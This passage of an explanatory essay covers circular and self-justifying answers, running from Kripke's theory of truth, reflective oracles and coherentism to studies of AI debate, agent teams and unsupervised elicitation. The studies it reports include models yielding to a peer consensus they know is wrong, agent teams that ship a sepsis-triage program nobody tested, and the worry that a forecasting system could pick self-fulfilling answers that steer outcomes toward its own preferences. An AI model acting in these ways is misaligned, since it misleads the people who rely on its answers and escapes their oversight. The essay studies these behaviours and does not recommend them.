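Kripke's set of grounded truths is harder still to compute. *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (Speranski, 2017) surveys the results for languages that can express arithmetic. John Burgess showed that under the strong Kleene rules the set is Π¹₁-complete, meaning that deciding whether a sentence belongs to it is as hard as deciding any claim that begins "for every set of whole numbers" and otherwise mentions only individual numbers. No program could list all the grounded truths and nothing else. Under the weak Kleene rules, the problem can be easier, depending on the code that represents sentences as numbers.

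Delegation schemes avoid the extra difficulty of Kripke's set because a delegate that finishes has used only finitely many replies, so their grounded answers always have finite certificates. To check the tree of 63 answers in the pattern puzzle, a checker would need to rerun 63 agents, each with its delegates' replies already supplied.

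## Can a circular question have a good answer?

A numbering test rejects every answer that depends on itself. That is the right result for a question about a bridge, but the test also rejects some answers that people have good reason to accept. Suppose two drivers meet every morning on an island with one road and no traffic law. Each wants to know which side to drive on, and the best answer is whichever side the other uses. If both answer "left" or both answer "right", both are correct.

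The drivers' answers have the same structure as the manager's and the deputy's verdicts, since each copies the other, and Kripke's construction leaves them blank. But when two drivers agree on the left, their agreement makes the left the safe side, whereas agreeing that a bridge is safe doesn't strengthen its steel. Inspecting the road could not have given the drivers a better answer. Many questions about conventions and strategy are at least partly like this.

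Game theorists call a set of choices a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only their own choice. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but explaining how a player could reason their way to one is harder. If each player predicts the other by simulating the other's reasoning, neither simulation ever finishes.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the endless simulation with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. (Christiano is the same Paul Christiano who described HCH.) The programs may toss coins, so each has some probability of outputting 1 rather than 0. A question to the oracle names a program and a threshold, and asks whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than the threshold. The oracle follows three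 rules:

- If the probability is above the threshold, it always replies 1, meaning yes.
- If the probability is below the threshold, it always replies 0.
- If the two are exactly equal, it may reply at random, with any odds.

Each reply uses a fresh toss, so the same question can get different replies when there is a tie. The basic definition covers only programs that are certain to finish. Such a program can still query the oracle about itself, because the oracle replies at once without running anything.

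The rule for ties lets the oracle reply consistently to the liar, a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the reply. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle replies 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* were above 1/2, the oracle would always reply 1, so the program would never output 1. If 1 − *x* were below 1/2, the oracle would always reply 0, so the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *x* must be 1/2. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that every reflective oracle has to reply to the liar this way.

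A truth-teller program sends the oracle the same question and outputs the reply, so it outputs 1 with probability *x*, which can now be 0, 1/2 or 1. In a variant, any probability from 0 to 1 is possible. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than that number, and outputs the reply. If the oracle answers as though the probability were 0.37, the reply is 1 in 37 percent of cases, so 0.37 is correct. (Thresholds have to be fractions, so the program narrows down its random number digit by digit until the replies determine the output.) Fallenstein and colleagues discuss only the liar, but the other cases follow from their definition.

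| Program | Consistent probabilities of outputting 1 |
|---|---|
| Reverses the reply about itself | 1/2 |
| Repeats the reply, with the threshold at 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Repeats the reply, with a random threshold | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Outputs 1 whatever the reply | 1 |

Randomising therefore guarantees a consistent answer, but not a grounded one. If the truth-teller's question is whether a bridge is safe, an oracle's answer of 0.99 is no more informative about the bridge than an answer of 0.01. Gradual training had much the same effect, since it moved the liar's answer to one half and left the truth-teller's answer wherever it started.

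### Why a consistent oracle exists

The existence proof uses a table of probabilities. For every question, the table lists the probability that the oracle replies 1. For every program, at every point in its run, it lists the probability that the program will go on to output 1. An update recomputes each entry from the others. A program about to toss a fair coin gets the average of the entries for its two possible next states. A program about to consult the oracle gets the average weighted by the probabilities of the two replies. A question gets 1 if the entry for the program it is about is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and *any* number from 0 to 1 if there is a tie. A reflective oracle is a table that the update can leave unchanged.

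Because of the ties, the update allows a set of possible new tables rather than one. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers such updates. It requires that the update always allows at least one table, that any mixture of two allowed tables is also allowed, and that if the starting tables approach a limit and the new tables allowed for them approach a limit too, the update allows the second limit when it starts from the first. Fallenstein and colleagues check these conditions and apply a version of the theorem for infinite tables.

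The liar shows why the proof needs the rule for ties. The new reply probability is 1 when the old one is below 1/2 and 0 when the old one is above 1/2. A graph of new against old therefore jumps at 1/2, and a graph with such a jump can miss the diagonal line on which the two values are equal. The rule allows every value at 1/2, which fills the jump with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal.

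This proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which shows that a fixed point exists but not how to construct it or which to choose if there are several, whereas Kripke's proof constructs a particular one.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's reply probabilities, although nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The paper also shows that a reflective oracle can't in general reveal whether a program will ever stop, even though it answers questions about what programs output. For programs that may run forever, an extended definition lets the oracle assign the missing probability to either output. Suppose a program can only output 1 or run forever. If the oracle replies "yes, it outputs 1", the program may output 1, or it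 may run forever and the oracle has assigned the missing probability to 1.

### Matching pennies

To choose between two actions, 0 and 1, an agent in Fallenstein and colleagues' model uses a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2,

where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the expected payoffs of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes the action that matches the reply. A tie does no harm, because both actions are then equally good.

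When several agents play a game, each agent's helper program must account for the other agents' choices, which come from the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on these questions. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the choices match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that Ann and Ben choose heads. Ann wins *b* on average with heads and 1 − *b* with tails, so her helper program outputs 1 with probability (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2 = *b*. She therefore asks whether *b* is above 1/2. By the same calculation, Ben asks whether 1 − *a* is above 1/2.

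If *b* were above 1/2, Ann would always choose heads, so Ben would always choose tails and *b* would be 0. If *b* were below 1/2, Ann would always choose tails, so Ben would always choose heads and *b* would be 1. So *b* must be exactly 1/2. Then *a* must be 1/2 as well, since otherwise Ben would always make the same choice.

Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match and Ben wins if they differ, so Ann tries to copy Ben while Ben tries to reverse Ann. The manager and the distrustful deputy were in the same kind of circle, and their only fixed point was blank. For Ann and Ben, "toss a fair coin" is a good answer because it gives the other player no bias to exploit. If Ann instead chose heads 60 percent of the time, Ben could win 60 percent of the games by always choosing tails.

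The drivers have three consistent solutions: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin every morning. The last is also a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who faces a coin-tosser does equally well on either side, but it puts them on a collision course half the time. So consistent answers to a circular question can be legitimate and still differ a great deal in quality.

### Players who have to learn

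This assumes that the players share one oracle. If each driver had a separate oracle, one might settle on left and the other on right. Both answers would be self-consistent, but the drivers would crash.

The agents described so far also know how the others choose. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players of a repeated game who don't know this can learn to play close to an equilibrium, provided that each initially gives some probability to what the others will actually do. This condition, which they called a "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the set of strategies that players consider possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

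Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set. In a known repeated game, players with suitable beliefs over this set eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The result extends to players who don't know which game they are in, as long as they explore enough, and their strategies can be limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that everyone uses the same oracle, but suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Copies of one language model may also come close to using the same oracle, since shared training probably leads them to break many ties the same way.

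Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. A reflective oracle can assign the probability of programs that never finish arbitrarily. The researchers consider this a drawback and construct another oracle that leaves this probability out. But all agents using the new oracle must start from the same prior beliefs, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan optimally over an unlimited future.

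Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents consider only what their own action causes, so they would defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own choice as evidence of what their copy will choose, so they would cooperate. A good answer to a circular question can therefore also depend on what each agent infers from its own choice.

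Self-reference can even help a predictor learn about something outside itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the example of a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no known pattern. Kusum takes a rule that covers only the even bits and fills in the odd bits with the predictor's own forecasts. This is circular, because the completed rule is also one of the hypotheses behind those forecasts, but the reflective oracle keeps the two consistent. The rule and the predictor make the same forecasts on the odd bits, so they can differ only on the even bits, where the length of the rule's description limits how much worse the predictor can do. If that length, including a fixed overhead, is 100 bits, the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most what it would lose by guessing blindly on 100 of them.

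### Who chooses between consistent answers?

When several answers are consistent, whoever picks one has some power over the outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so if the AI announces 10 percent, her chance becomes 10 percent, and the same is true of 90 percent. An answer of 80 percent is also consistent, but only precariously. Heitzig doesn't object to this influence, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them, but worries that a capable system could learn to pick whichever answer leads to outcomes it prefers.

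Heitzig's remedy is to have the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain exactly the values that could come about if readers adopted and acted on some part of it. Usually several sets qualify, and the system reports the least of them, which we can build up from the probability that would result if the system refused to answer. For simple questions answered with a range, and under a mild assumption, the range runs from this no-answer probability to the value we would reach by repeatedly announcing a forecast and updating it.

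Suppose the startup would have a 50 percent chance if the system said nothing, and that 10, 80 and 90 percent are the only self-fulfilling values. Repeated announcements would drive the chance down from 50 to 10 percent, so the system reports "10 to 50 percent". If the chance without an answer were 85 percent, it would report "85 to 90 percent". The first range leaves out 90 percent, even though that forecast would also have come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, which makes the range wider. Neither version would help the drivers, because they need to know which side to take and the answer would be "left or right".

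Kripke's intrinsic fixed points, which conflict with no other fixed point, suggest another compromise. We could accept the ungrounded answers they contain, such as the "yes" for Q7, and leave the truth-teller blank. Kripke supports this rule when he writes that the largest intrinsic fixed point "makes no arbitrary choices in truth assignments". Two systems that both follow the rule could never disagree, and neither could influence the result.

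But an answer can be free of arbitrary choice and still have no support. Suppose Hugh is asked whether a bridge is safe, and he asks the machine the same question. If it says "safe", he agrees, and if it says "unsafe", he suspects an error and still says "safe". "Safe" is then an intrinsic answer even if the bridge is cracked, because it depends on Hugh's habits and not on the bridge's condition. Kripke thinks the smallest fixed point is probably the most natural model of truth.

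Accepting intrinsic answers is therefore too permissive for factual questions but too strict for the drivers, since "left" and "right" conflict and the rule rejects both. With reflective oracles, the closest equivalent would be to accept only the probabilities that all such oracles agree on. This would keep the probability of one half for the liar and for matching pennies, but would still leave the drivers without an answer.

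### HCH with a limited oracle

We can model HCH as a person who consults a reflective oracle about what the same person, with the same oracle, would answer. An unlimited oracle is too powerful, because it could report the output of any computation that finishes, however long it takes. A more realistic version limits the time each person has and the total size of the tree of consultations.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* shows that a time limit doesn't constrain a chain of programs if each program may give the next one more time than it had itself. A program could run a task for a while and, if the task didn't finish, ask the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially longer limit. A chain of such questions could complete any task that ever finishes, however small the first limit was. To prevent this, the post fixes one bound at the start for the whole chain. Only finitely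 many questions then fit within the bound, so an equilibrium among the programs should exist, although a reader commented that the existence proof is not yet rigorous.

Real loops are possible in this model of HCH because the definition in *Bounded Oracle Induction* allows a program to ask about others with the same size limit. One might object that an oracle with a size limit can presumably answer only about programs with smaller limits, in which case no program could ask about itself, but the definition is not that strict. If a program exceeds the limit, the oracle may reply at random.

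If limits must shrink with each delegation, like a shrinking budget, only one set of answers is consistent, but the answer to a circular question is whatever the last person guesses. If limits can stay the same, the drivers' question keeps its equilibria, but the definition no longer determines which one HCH returns.

Neither design lets the person in HCH learn. HCH captures a person at one moment, and because it is already a fixed point, consulting HCH about HCH adds nothing. *Logical induction* is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It resembles a market in which simple programs bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Each day's prices are also a fixed point, at which the bets balance. Unlike HCH, the market improves from day to day, because programs that bet against mistaken prices gain influence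 when proofs arrive.

A theorem shows that a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, and no comparable result exists for HCH. But the inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, so a betting program in the inductor's market with its own aims could gain influence by being right and misuse it a limited number of times before losing it. In HCH, a careful person might prevent this by choosing which ideas to pursue, although nobody knows how well that would work. The market also needs outside feedback, because little can correct a statement's price if no proof or observation ever bears on the statement.

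### Where can reasons end?

Philosophers have argued about circular support since antiquity. If we ask for the reason behind a belief, then for the reason behind that reason, and so on, the chain of reasons must stop, loop or go on forever. *Foundationalists* hold that justified beliefs rest on chains that stop, for example in perception. *Coherentists* hold that beliefs can support one another and are justified by how well the whole system fits together. *Infinitists* accept an endless series of reasons, as long as a new one is always available.

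Foundationalists have to explain why the stopping points deserve trust. Hugh's belief that rust never weakens steel illustrates the problem, because it is grounded but false. Coherentists have to explain why a consistent novel is less credible than a history book. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, answered that a system of beliefs must also respond to observations that arise spontaneously. Critics replied that this reintroduces foundations, and BonJour later became a foundationalist.

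An endless chain of claims can give its first claim a definite probability if each link is only probable. David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg examine such chains in *Fading Foundations* (2017). Suppose each claim is 90 percent likely if the next claim is true and 20 percent likely if it is false. A claim's probability is then 0.2 plus 0.7 times the probability of the next one. Whether the claim twenty links away is true changes the probability of the first by only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percentage points. In an endless chain, the first claim has a probability of exactly two thirds, with no last claim to support it. In Kripke's endless series, each sentence repeats the next, so the multiplier is 1 instead of 0.7 and the influence of distant sentences never fades. The figures of 90 and 20 percent in the probable chain still need support from somewhere.

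Coherentism faces a more direct problem with probability. Peter Klein, the best-known infinitist, and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making beliefs more coherent can make them less likely to be true. In their example, a detective believes a suspect committed a murder, although a credible witness reports seeing the suspect 200 miles away at the time. If the detective also believes the witness saw the suspect's identical twin, the story fits together better. But the expanded story can't be more probable than the original, because it adds a claim that might be false.

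Defenders of coherence can reply that we should compare stories of the same size and ask how likely each is given that several sources reported it. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann did this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and proved that no ranking of sets of claims by coherence alone always puts the more probable set first. In an example that uses their approach, three inspectors each examine a different part of a bridge (the deck, the cables or the piers), and all three report that their part is sound. Each is right with the same probability, independently of the others.

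| | Bridge A | Bridge B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all three parts sound | 10% | 10% |
| One part faulty | 10% | 0% |
| Two parts faulty | 0% | 50% |
| All three parts faulty | 80% | 40% |
| All sound, after reports from inspectors who are right 90% of the time | 89% | 94% |
| All sound, after reports from inspectors who are right 60% of the time | 25% | 23% |

The reports on Bridge B are more likely to all be true if the inspectors are good, while those on Bridge A are more likely to all be true if the inspectors are poor. Whichever set we call more coherent, the ranking will be wrong for one group of inspectors. Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005), and stressed that agreement between witnesses is not evidence unless they are at least somewhat independent and individually credible to some degree.

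### When does agreement count as evidence?

Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question at first, and two independent sources are each right 60 percent of the time. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent. If five such sources all agree, it rises to about 88 percent. But if the second source copies the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 60 percent no matter how many more copies are added.

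Intermediate cases depend on how often the second source would agree with a right answer and how often with a wrong one.

| Second source | Agrees if the first is right | Agrees if the first is wrong | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 69% |
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise independent | 80% | 70% | 63% |
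| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Reads the first answer and checks it | 95% | 30% | 83% |

The two middle columns show that a second agent's agreement is evidence only if that agent would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. The last row shows that full independence isn't necessary, because a checker who has read the first answer can add more than an independent source of modest quality. But the second agent needs some access to the facts that doesn't depend on the first agent or a source they share. The manager and the deputy have no such access, and two copies of a language model that read the same mistaken document have little.

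The condition applies to questions that have an answer before anyone gives one. The drivers do better by copying than by choosing independently. If each independently chose the left 60 percent of the time, they would be on the same side only 52 percent of the time. If one copied the other, they would match every morning.

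## Do present AI systems give self-justifying answers?

Few researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems' answers are grounded. But several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant because they recorded how the systems reached their answers, as well as whether the answers were right.

### Right answers without a valid proof

Yang and colleagues, whose theory of recursive agents uses the least fixed point, also trained small models to judge whether the player to move can force a win in Go positions on a 4×4 board. An exact solver supplied the correct labels by working backwards from finished games, which always have a winner because the scoring includes a half-point. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. When these rules give no further labels, the solver marks the remaining positions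 as draws.

Captures can bring back an earlier position, so lines of play can form loops. The wins and losses are the least fixed point of the solver's rules, and the draws are the ungrounded positions. The solver can safely label these positions as draws because it has the full list of legal moves, just as the road map showed every free road.

Even a position with a correct label can have a circular proof. To prove a win, the solver follows whichever winning move comes first in a fixed order. Suppose a position has two winning moves. The first leads to a position that is lost for the opponent only because play from there returns to the original position, which is a win. The second wins outright, so the original position is grounded, but the solver follows the first, so its proof never ends. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they kept only positions whose proofs are finite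 and involve no draws, which would exclude it.

Yang and colleagues then trained the same small network on these proofs in three formats. In the chain-of-thought format, the model writes the whole proof as one long text. In PENCIL, an earlier method, the model also works in one text but erases finished parts and keeps their results. The recursive model opens a separate context for each position it has to examine, and each context returns only "win" or "lose". They tested each version on 256 new positions, first checking only the final label and then also replaying the proof.

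| Format | Correct label | Correct label with a valid proof | Correct label without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 96.9% | 81.6% | 39 positions |
| PENCIL | 96.5% | 90.6% | 15 positions |
| Recursive model | 99.2% | 96.9% | 6 positions |

The three versions' final labels are almost equally accurate. But chain of thought failed to produce a valid proof for 47 positions and still labeled 39 of them correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the right label through shortcuts, since there are only two labels and the board is small.

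The paper gives two descriptions of the replay check, which determines how much a valid proof guarantees. According to the main text, every result passed back must match the solver's label, but the appendix lists only checks on format and on whether the moves and boards are legal. If only the appendix's checks were applied, some "valid" proofs might contain wrong intermediate results.

These unsupported answers aren't self-justifying in the strict sense, because every test position was grounded and nothing shows that the models used circular reasoning. The experiment measures how often the models give a right answer without the reasoning that should support it. It doesn't show what they would do with a draw. They learned to answer only "win" or "lose", so they would have to guess or keep searching until they ran out of steps.

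In a second experiment, the researchers trained a larger model to decide whether logic puzzles have a solution and scored only the final yes or no. The recursive model got 64 percent of the hard puzzles right. A model that solved 28 percent and guessed at random on the rest would average the same score, so this result doesn't show how many answers had support.

### Teams in which nobody checks

In the bridge example, the manager and the deputy each relied on the other to have looked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied something similar in teams of software agents. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the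 given data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager gave each of eight coders one part of the program. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the other two models.

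Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, which fell to 4 after adjusting for these behaviours, so they statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

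On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap. Mythos Preview's team was 3 points worse than the single agent, and the other models' teams were 12 to 17 points worse. Diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for the tendency to leave a problem to others, therefore explains the gap well on the first task but poorly on the second.

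| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | No reliable improvement, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety |
| A group chat | Helped some models on the sepsis task |
| A written safety specification | Modest and uneven improvement |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | Often a large improvement, but uneven |
| The specification and the responsible coder together | The most reliable, though Opus 4.6 stayed 8 points behind on the news task |

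The responsible coder seems to have helped mainly by getting someone to test and fix the whole program. The specification hardly changed how often anyone tested, but it probably led agents to make more cautious choices in their own parts of the program.

A team that delivers such a program implies that it works. That claim could rest on eight true reports that individual parts are finished, even though no one has observed the whole program. This can happen without a loop. Srinivasan and colleagues measured what agents did and how the programs performed, but didn't trace the support for what agents said about the programs. So we can't tell how many teams claimed that their program was safe, or whether they were repeating one another.

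### How often do models adopt a shared wrong answer?

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, see each other's answers and answer again. They usually try to agree, unlike two rivals debating before a judge. An answer can then spread among the models without any of them deriving it.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss 4,158 multiple-choice questions over four rounds. At the end, the models agreed unanimously on 4,020 questions, and their shared answer was wrong on 586 of those, about 15 percent. Unanimous answers were right 95 percent of the time in mathematics but only 68 percent in law.

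Their figures also show that the models were more likely to end up with a unanimous wrong answer when they had disagreed before the discussion. This happened on 469 of the 1,963 questions they disagreed on at first (24 percent), compared with 117 of the 2,195 they agreed on from the start (5 percent). The disputed questions were probably harder, so the discussion may not have caused the whole difference. But the models ended up unanimous on 97 percent of all questions, so final unanimity was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

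The models' stated probabilities contained more information. Wang and colleagues averaged them and used questions with known answers to set a cut-off for which options remained plausible. More than one option remained for 82 percent of the unanimous wrong answers, but also for 32 percent of the unanimous right ones. A simple rule that accepted an answer only if its average probability was at least 95 percent did about as well. In mathematics, the method caught 11 percent of the wrong answers, so a group of models can agree on a wrong answer and also be confident in it.

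A model that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it without the discussion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on questions where the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, the copies changed 37 percent of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29 percent to another copy's answer after seeing the others' answers but not their reasons.

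Of these 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another, so copying a bare answer did slightly more good than harm. Showing the reasons as well improved individual answers but not the majority vote, which was right on 77.35 percent of all 4,900 questions, the same as after the copies had reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full discussion corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, and it used 57 percent more text.

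Hao and colleagues also varied how many of four peers gave the right answer. The model was right 5.6 percent of the time when no peers were right, 14 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were, and 89.2 percent when three were. Its answer depended heavily on what the peers said, which helps when they have worked out their answers but hurts when they have copied them.

Stronger models seem to resist a wrong consensus better. In a study of logic puzzles, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. When the group began with a wrong consensus, gemini-2.5-flash corrected it in 34.4 percent of cases and gpt-5-mini in 30 percent, but the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in only 3.6 percent. Telling models to care about being right doesn't appear to be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) added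 a promised payoff for correct answers to the instructions, but the number of changes from right to wrong didn't fall significantly, and in many cases it rose.

### What remains inside a model that gives in?

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined whether a model that adopts the group's answer still has the basis for its own. The questions had an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B switched to it in 8 percent of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25 percent, Qwen3.6-27B in 39 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 90 percent.

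The researchers then examined the models' internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model is close to producing. They measured how often the middle step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated control. Among models that had given in, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 for Llama. So in three of the four models, the middle step toward the right answer was still detectable while the model stated the wrong one.

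When Qwen3.5-4B could not see its earlier answer, it gave in 89 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when it could. It had learned the same facts in both conditions, so its resistance must have depended largely on seeing its earlier answer. Repeating its own answer and repeating a peer's look different, but the model can do either without going back to the evidence.

An answer may not depend on a premise, even when that premise can be detected inside the model. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the internal signal for the middle step, the two Qwen models returned to their original answers. Gemma didn't, although the signal was about as easy to detect in it. All four models are fairly small, and the peers followed a script, so the rates may not apply to the strongest systems or to ordinary discussions.

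Models don't always yield to each other. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 questions of opinion. They kept their initial choice in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons, but the agreement they reported changed with their instructions. They strongly agreed with each other in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the group, when told to be friendly, and in 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile.

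If the models' agreement depends on the tone of their instructions, it is poor evidence for the view they agree on. But a stable answer may also be ungrounded, like the answer to a self-repeating question. Qian's questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models were right to keep their views.

### Training on labels that predict each other

Some training methods use agreement among a model's own answers as their main signal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), to train models on questions that people can't reliably answer. ICM takes a list of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for a set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together. The model then trains on those labels.

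Labels fit together if the model can predict each one from the others. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes it, the score for *N* claims is

log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*_N,

where *p*ₙ is the probability the model gives to the label of claim *n* after seeing all the other claims with their labels. The highest possible score is 0, when every label is certain given the rest.

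On its own, this score favours useless answers. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 sensible labels a 90 percent probability, given the others. The score is 100 × log₂ 0.9, or about −15.2. If we label every claim "true" instead, the model will soon assign "true" a probability of, say, 99 percent each time, and the score rises to about −1.4.

Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for logical contradictions. Two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be right if they end in different numbers, which rules out labelling every solution "true". That rule alone would still allow labelling every solution "false". A stricter rule is possible for comparisons, because if A and B aren't equally good, exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" is true.

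These rules exclude some consistent sets of labels, but they don't connect the remaining sets to the facts. That connection has to come from pretraining, where the word "true" mostly accompanied true claims. This often works well. The post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* lists three tests: checking maths solutions, spotting common misconceptions, and judging which of two replies is more helpful. On several datasets, models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels.

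ICM can't find a distinction that isn't already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who happens to prefer poems about the sun. Nothing in the unlabelled poems indicates that preference, so ICM will produce labels that are consistent with some other distinction.

A small change to the score makes missing support easier to see. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* compares ICM's score with one that predicts each label only from the labels earlier in the list. Suppose the list contains only the manager's and the deputy's verdicts on the bridge, and that each verdict has a probability of 0.5 by itself and 0.99 given the other. ICM's score is 2 × log₂ 0.99, or about −0.03, which is nearly perfect. The other score is log₂ 0.5 + log₂ 0.99, or about −1.01, because there is no earlier label from which to predict the first verdict. (The example isn't in the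 paper, but it follows from the two formulas.) Neither score favors "safe" over "unsafe", since both pairs of verdicts score the same, but the second score includes a penalty for having to guess the first verdict.

### When a model learns from its own judgments

A simpler method is even closer to the rounds of training described earlier. The model labels a set of claims, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels as examples in the prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simple methods like this with ICM and found that repeated labelling was about as accurate and used much less compute.

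Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested it and several other methods, though not ICM itself, under harder conditions. One dataset contained political statements that were accurate or inaccurate and left- or right-leaning, with no correlation between the two. Most methods did well when instructed to sort the statements by political leaning and badly when instructed to sort them by accuracy. Both ways of sorting are consistent, and the methods mostly found the one that was more prominent in the model.

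The same happened with solutions to maths problems. The researchers changed one of each pair of solutions at random, for example by adding exclamation marks or mentioning that some character agreed with it. Accuracy fell most for the most noticeable changes, even though none was relevant to the maths.

Some other datasets contained almost nothing but harmless computer commands. Others combined maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. Ideally, a method would give the opinions middle scores, but none did so reliably. As with the self-repeating question, the model had no good way to leave an entry blank. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

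Some of the methods search the model's internal activity for a direction that separates claims from their opposites. Such a search can find two consistent groups but can't identify which one is true, since swapping "true" and "false" everywhere fits equally well. In their evaluation, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever labeling better matched the correct answers. That is reasonable for a test, but it means the final step relied on information from outside the method.

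These results show that a model's labels can be consistent with each other and still track the wrong property, but they don't show which individual labels were self-justifying. A model might label one solution "true" because it can do the sum, and label the next "true" only because it resembles the first.

A few outside facts can make a large difference. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer survey questions. In a further step, a person answered the four questions whose labels ICM was least sure of, and the system held those four labels fixed while it worked out the others again. Accuracy rose substantially for the three groups with the worst predictions, including by 33 percent for Nigeria. The coherence score fell, because the old labels had fitted together better than the more accurate ones did.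 Other groups showed no significant change.

### How could we measure groundedness directly?

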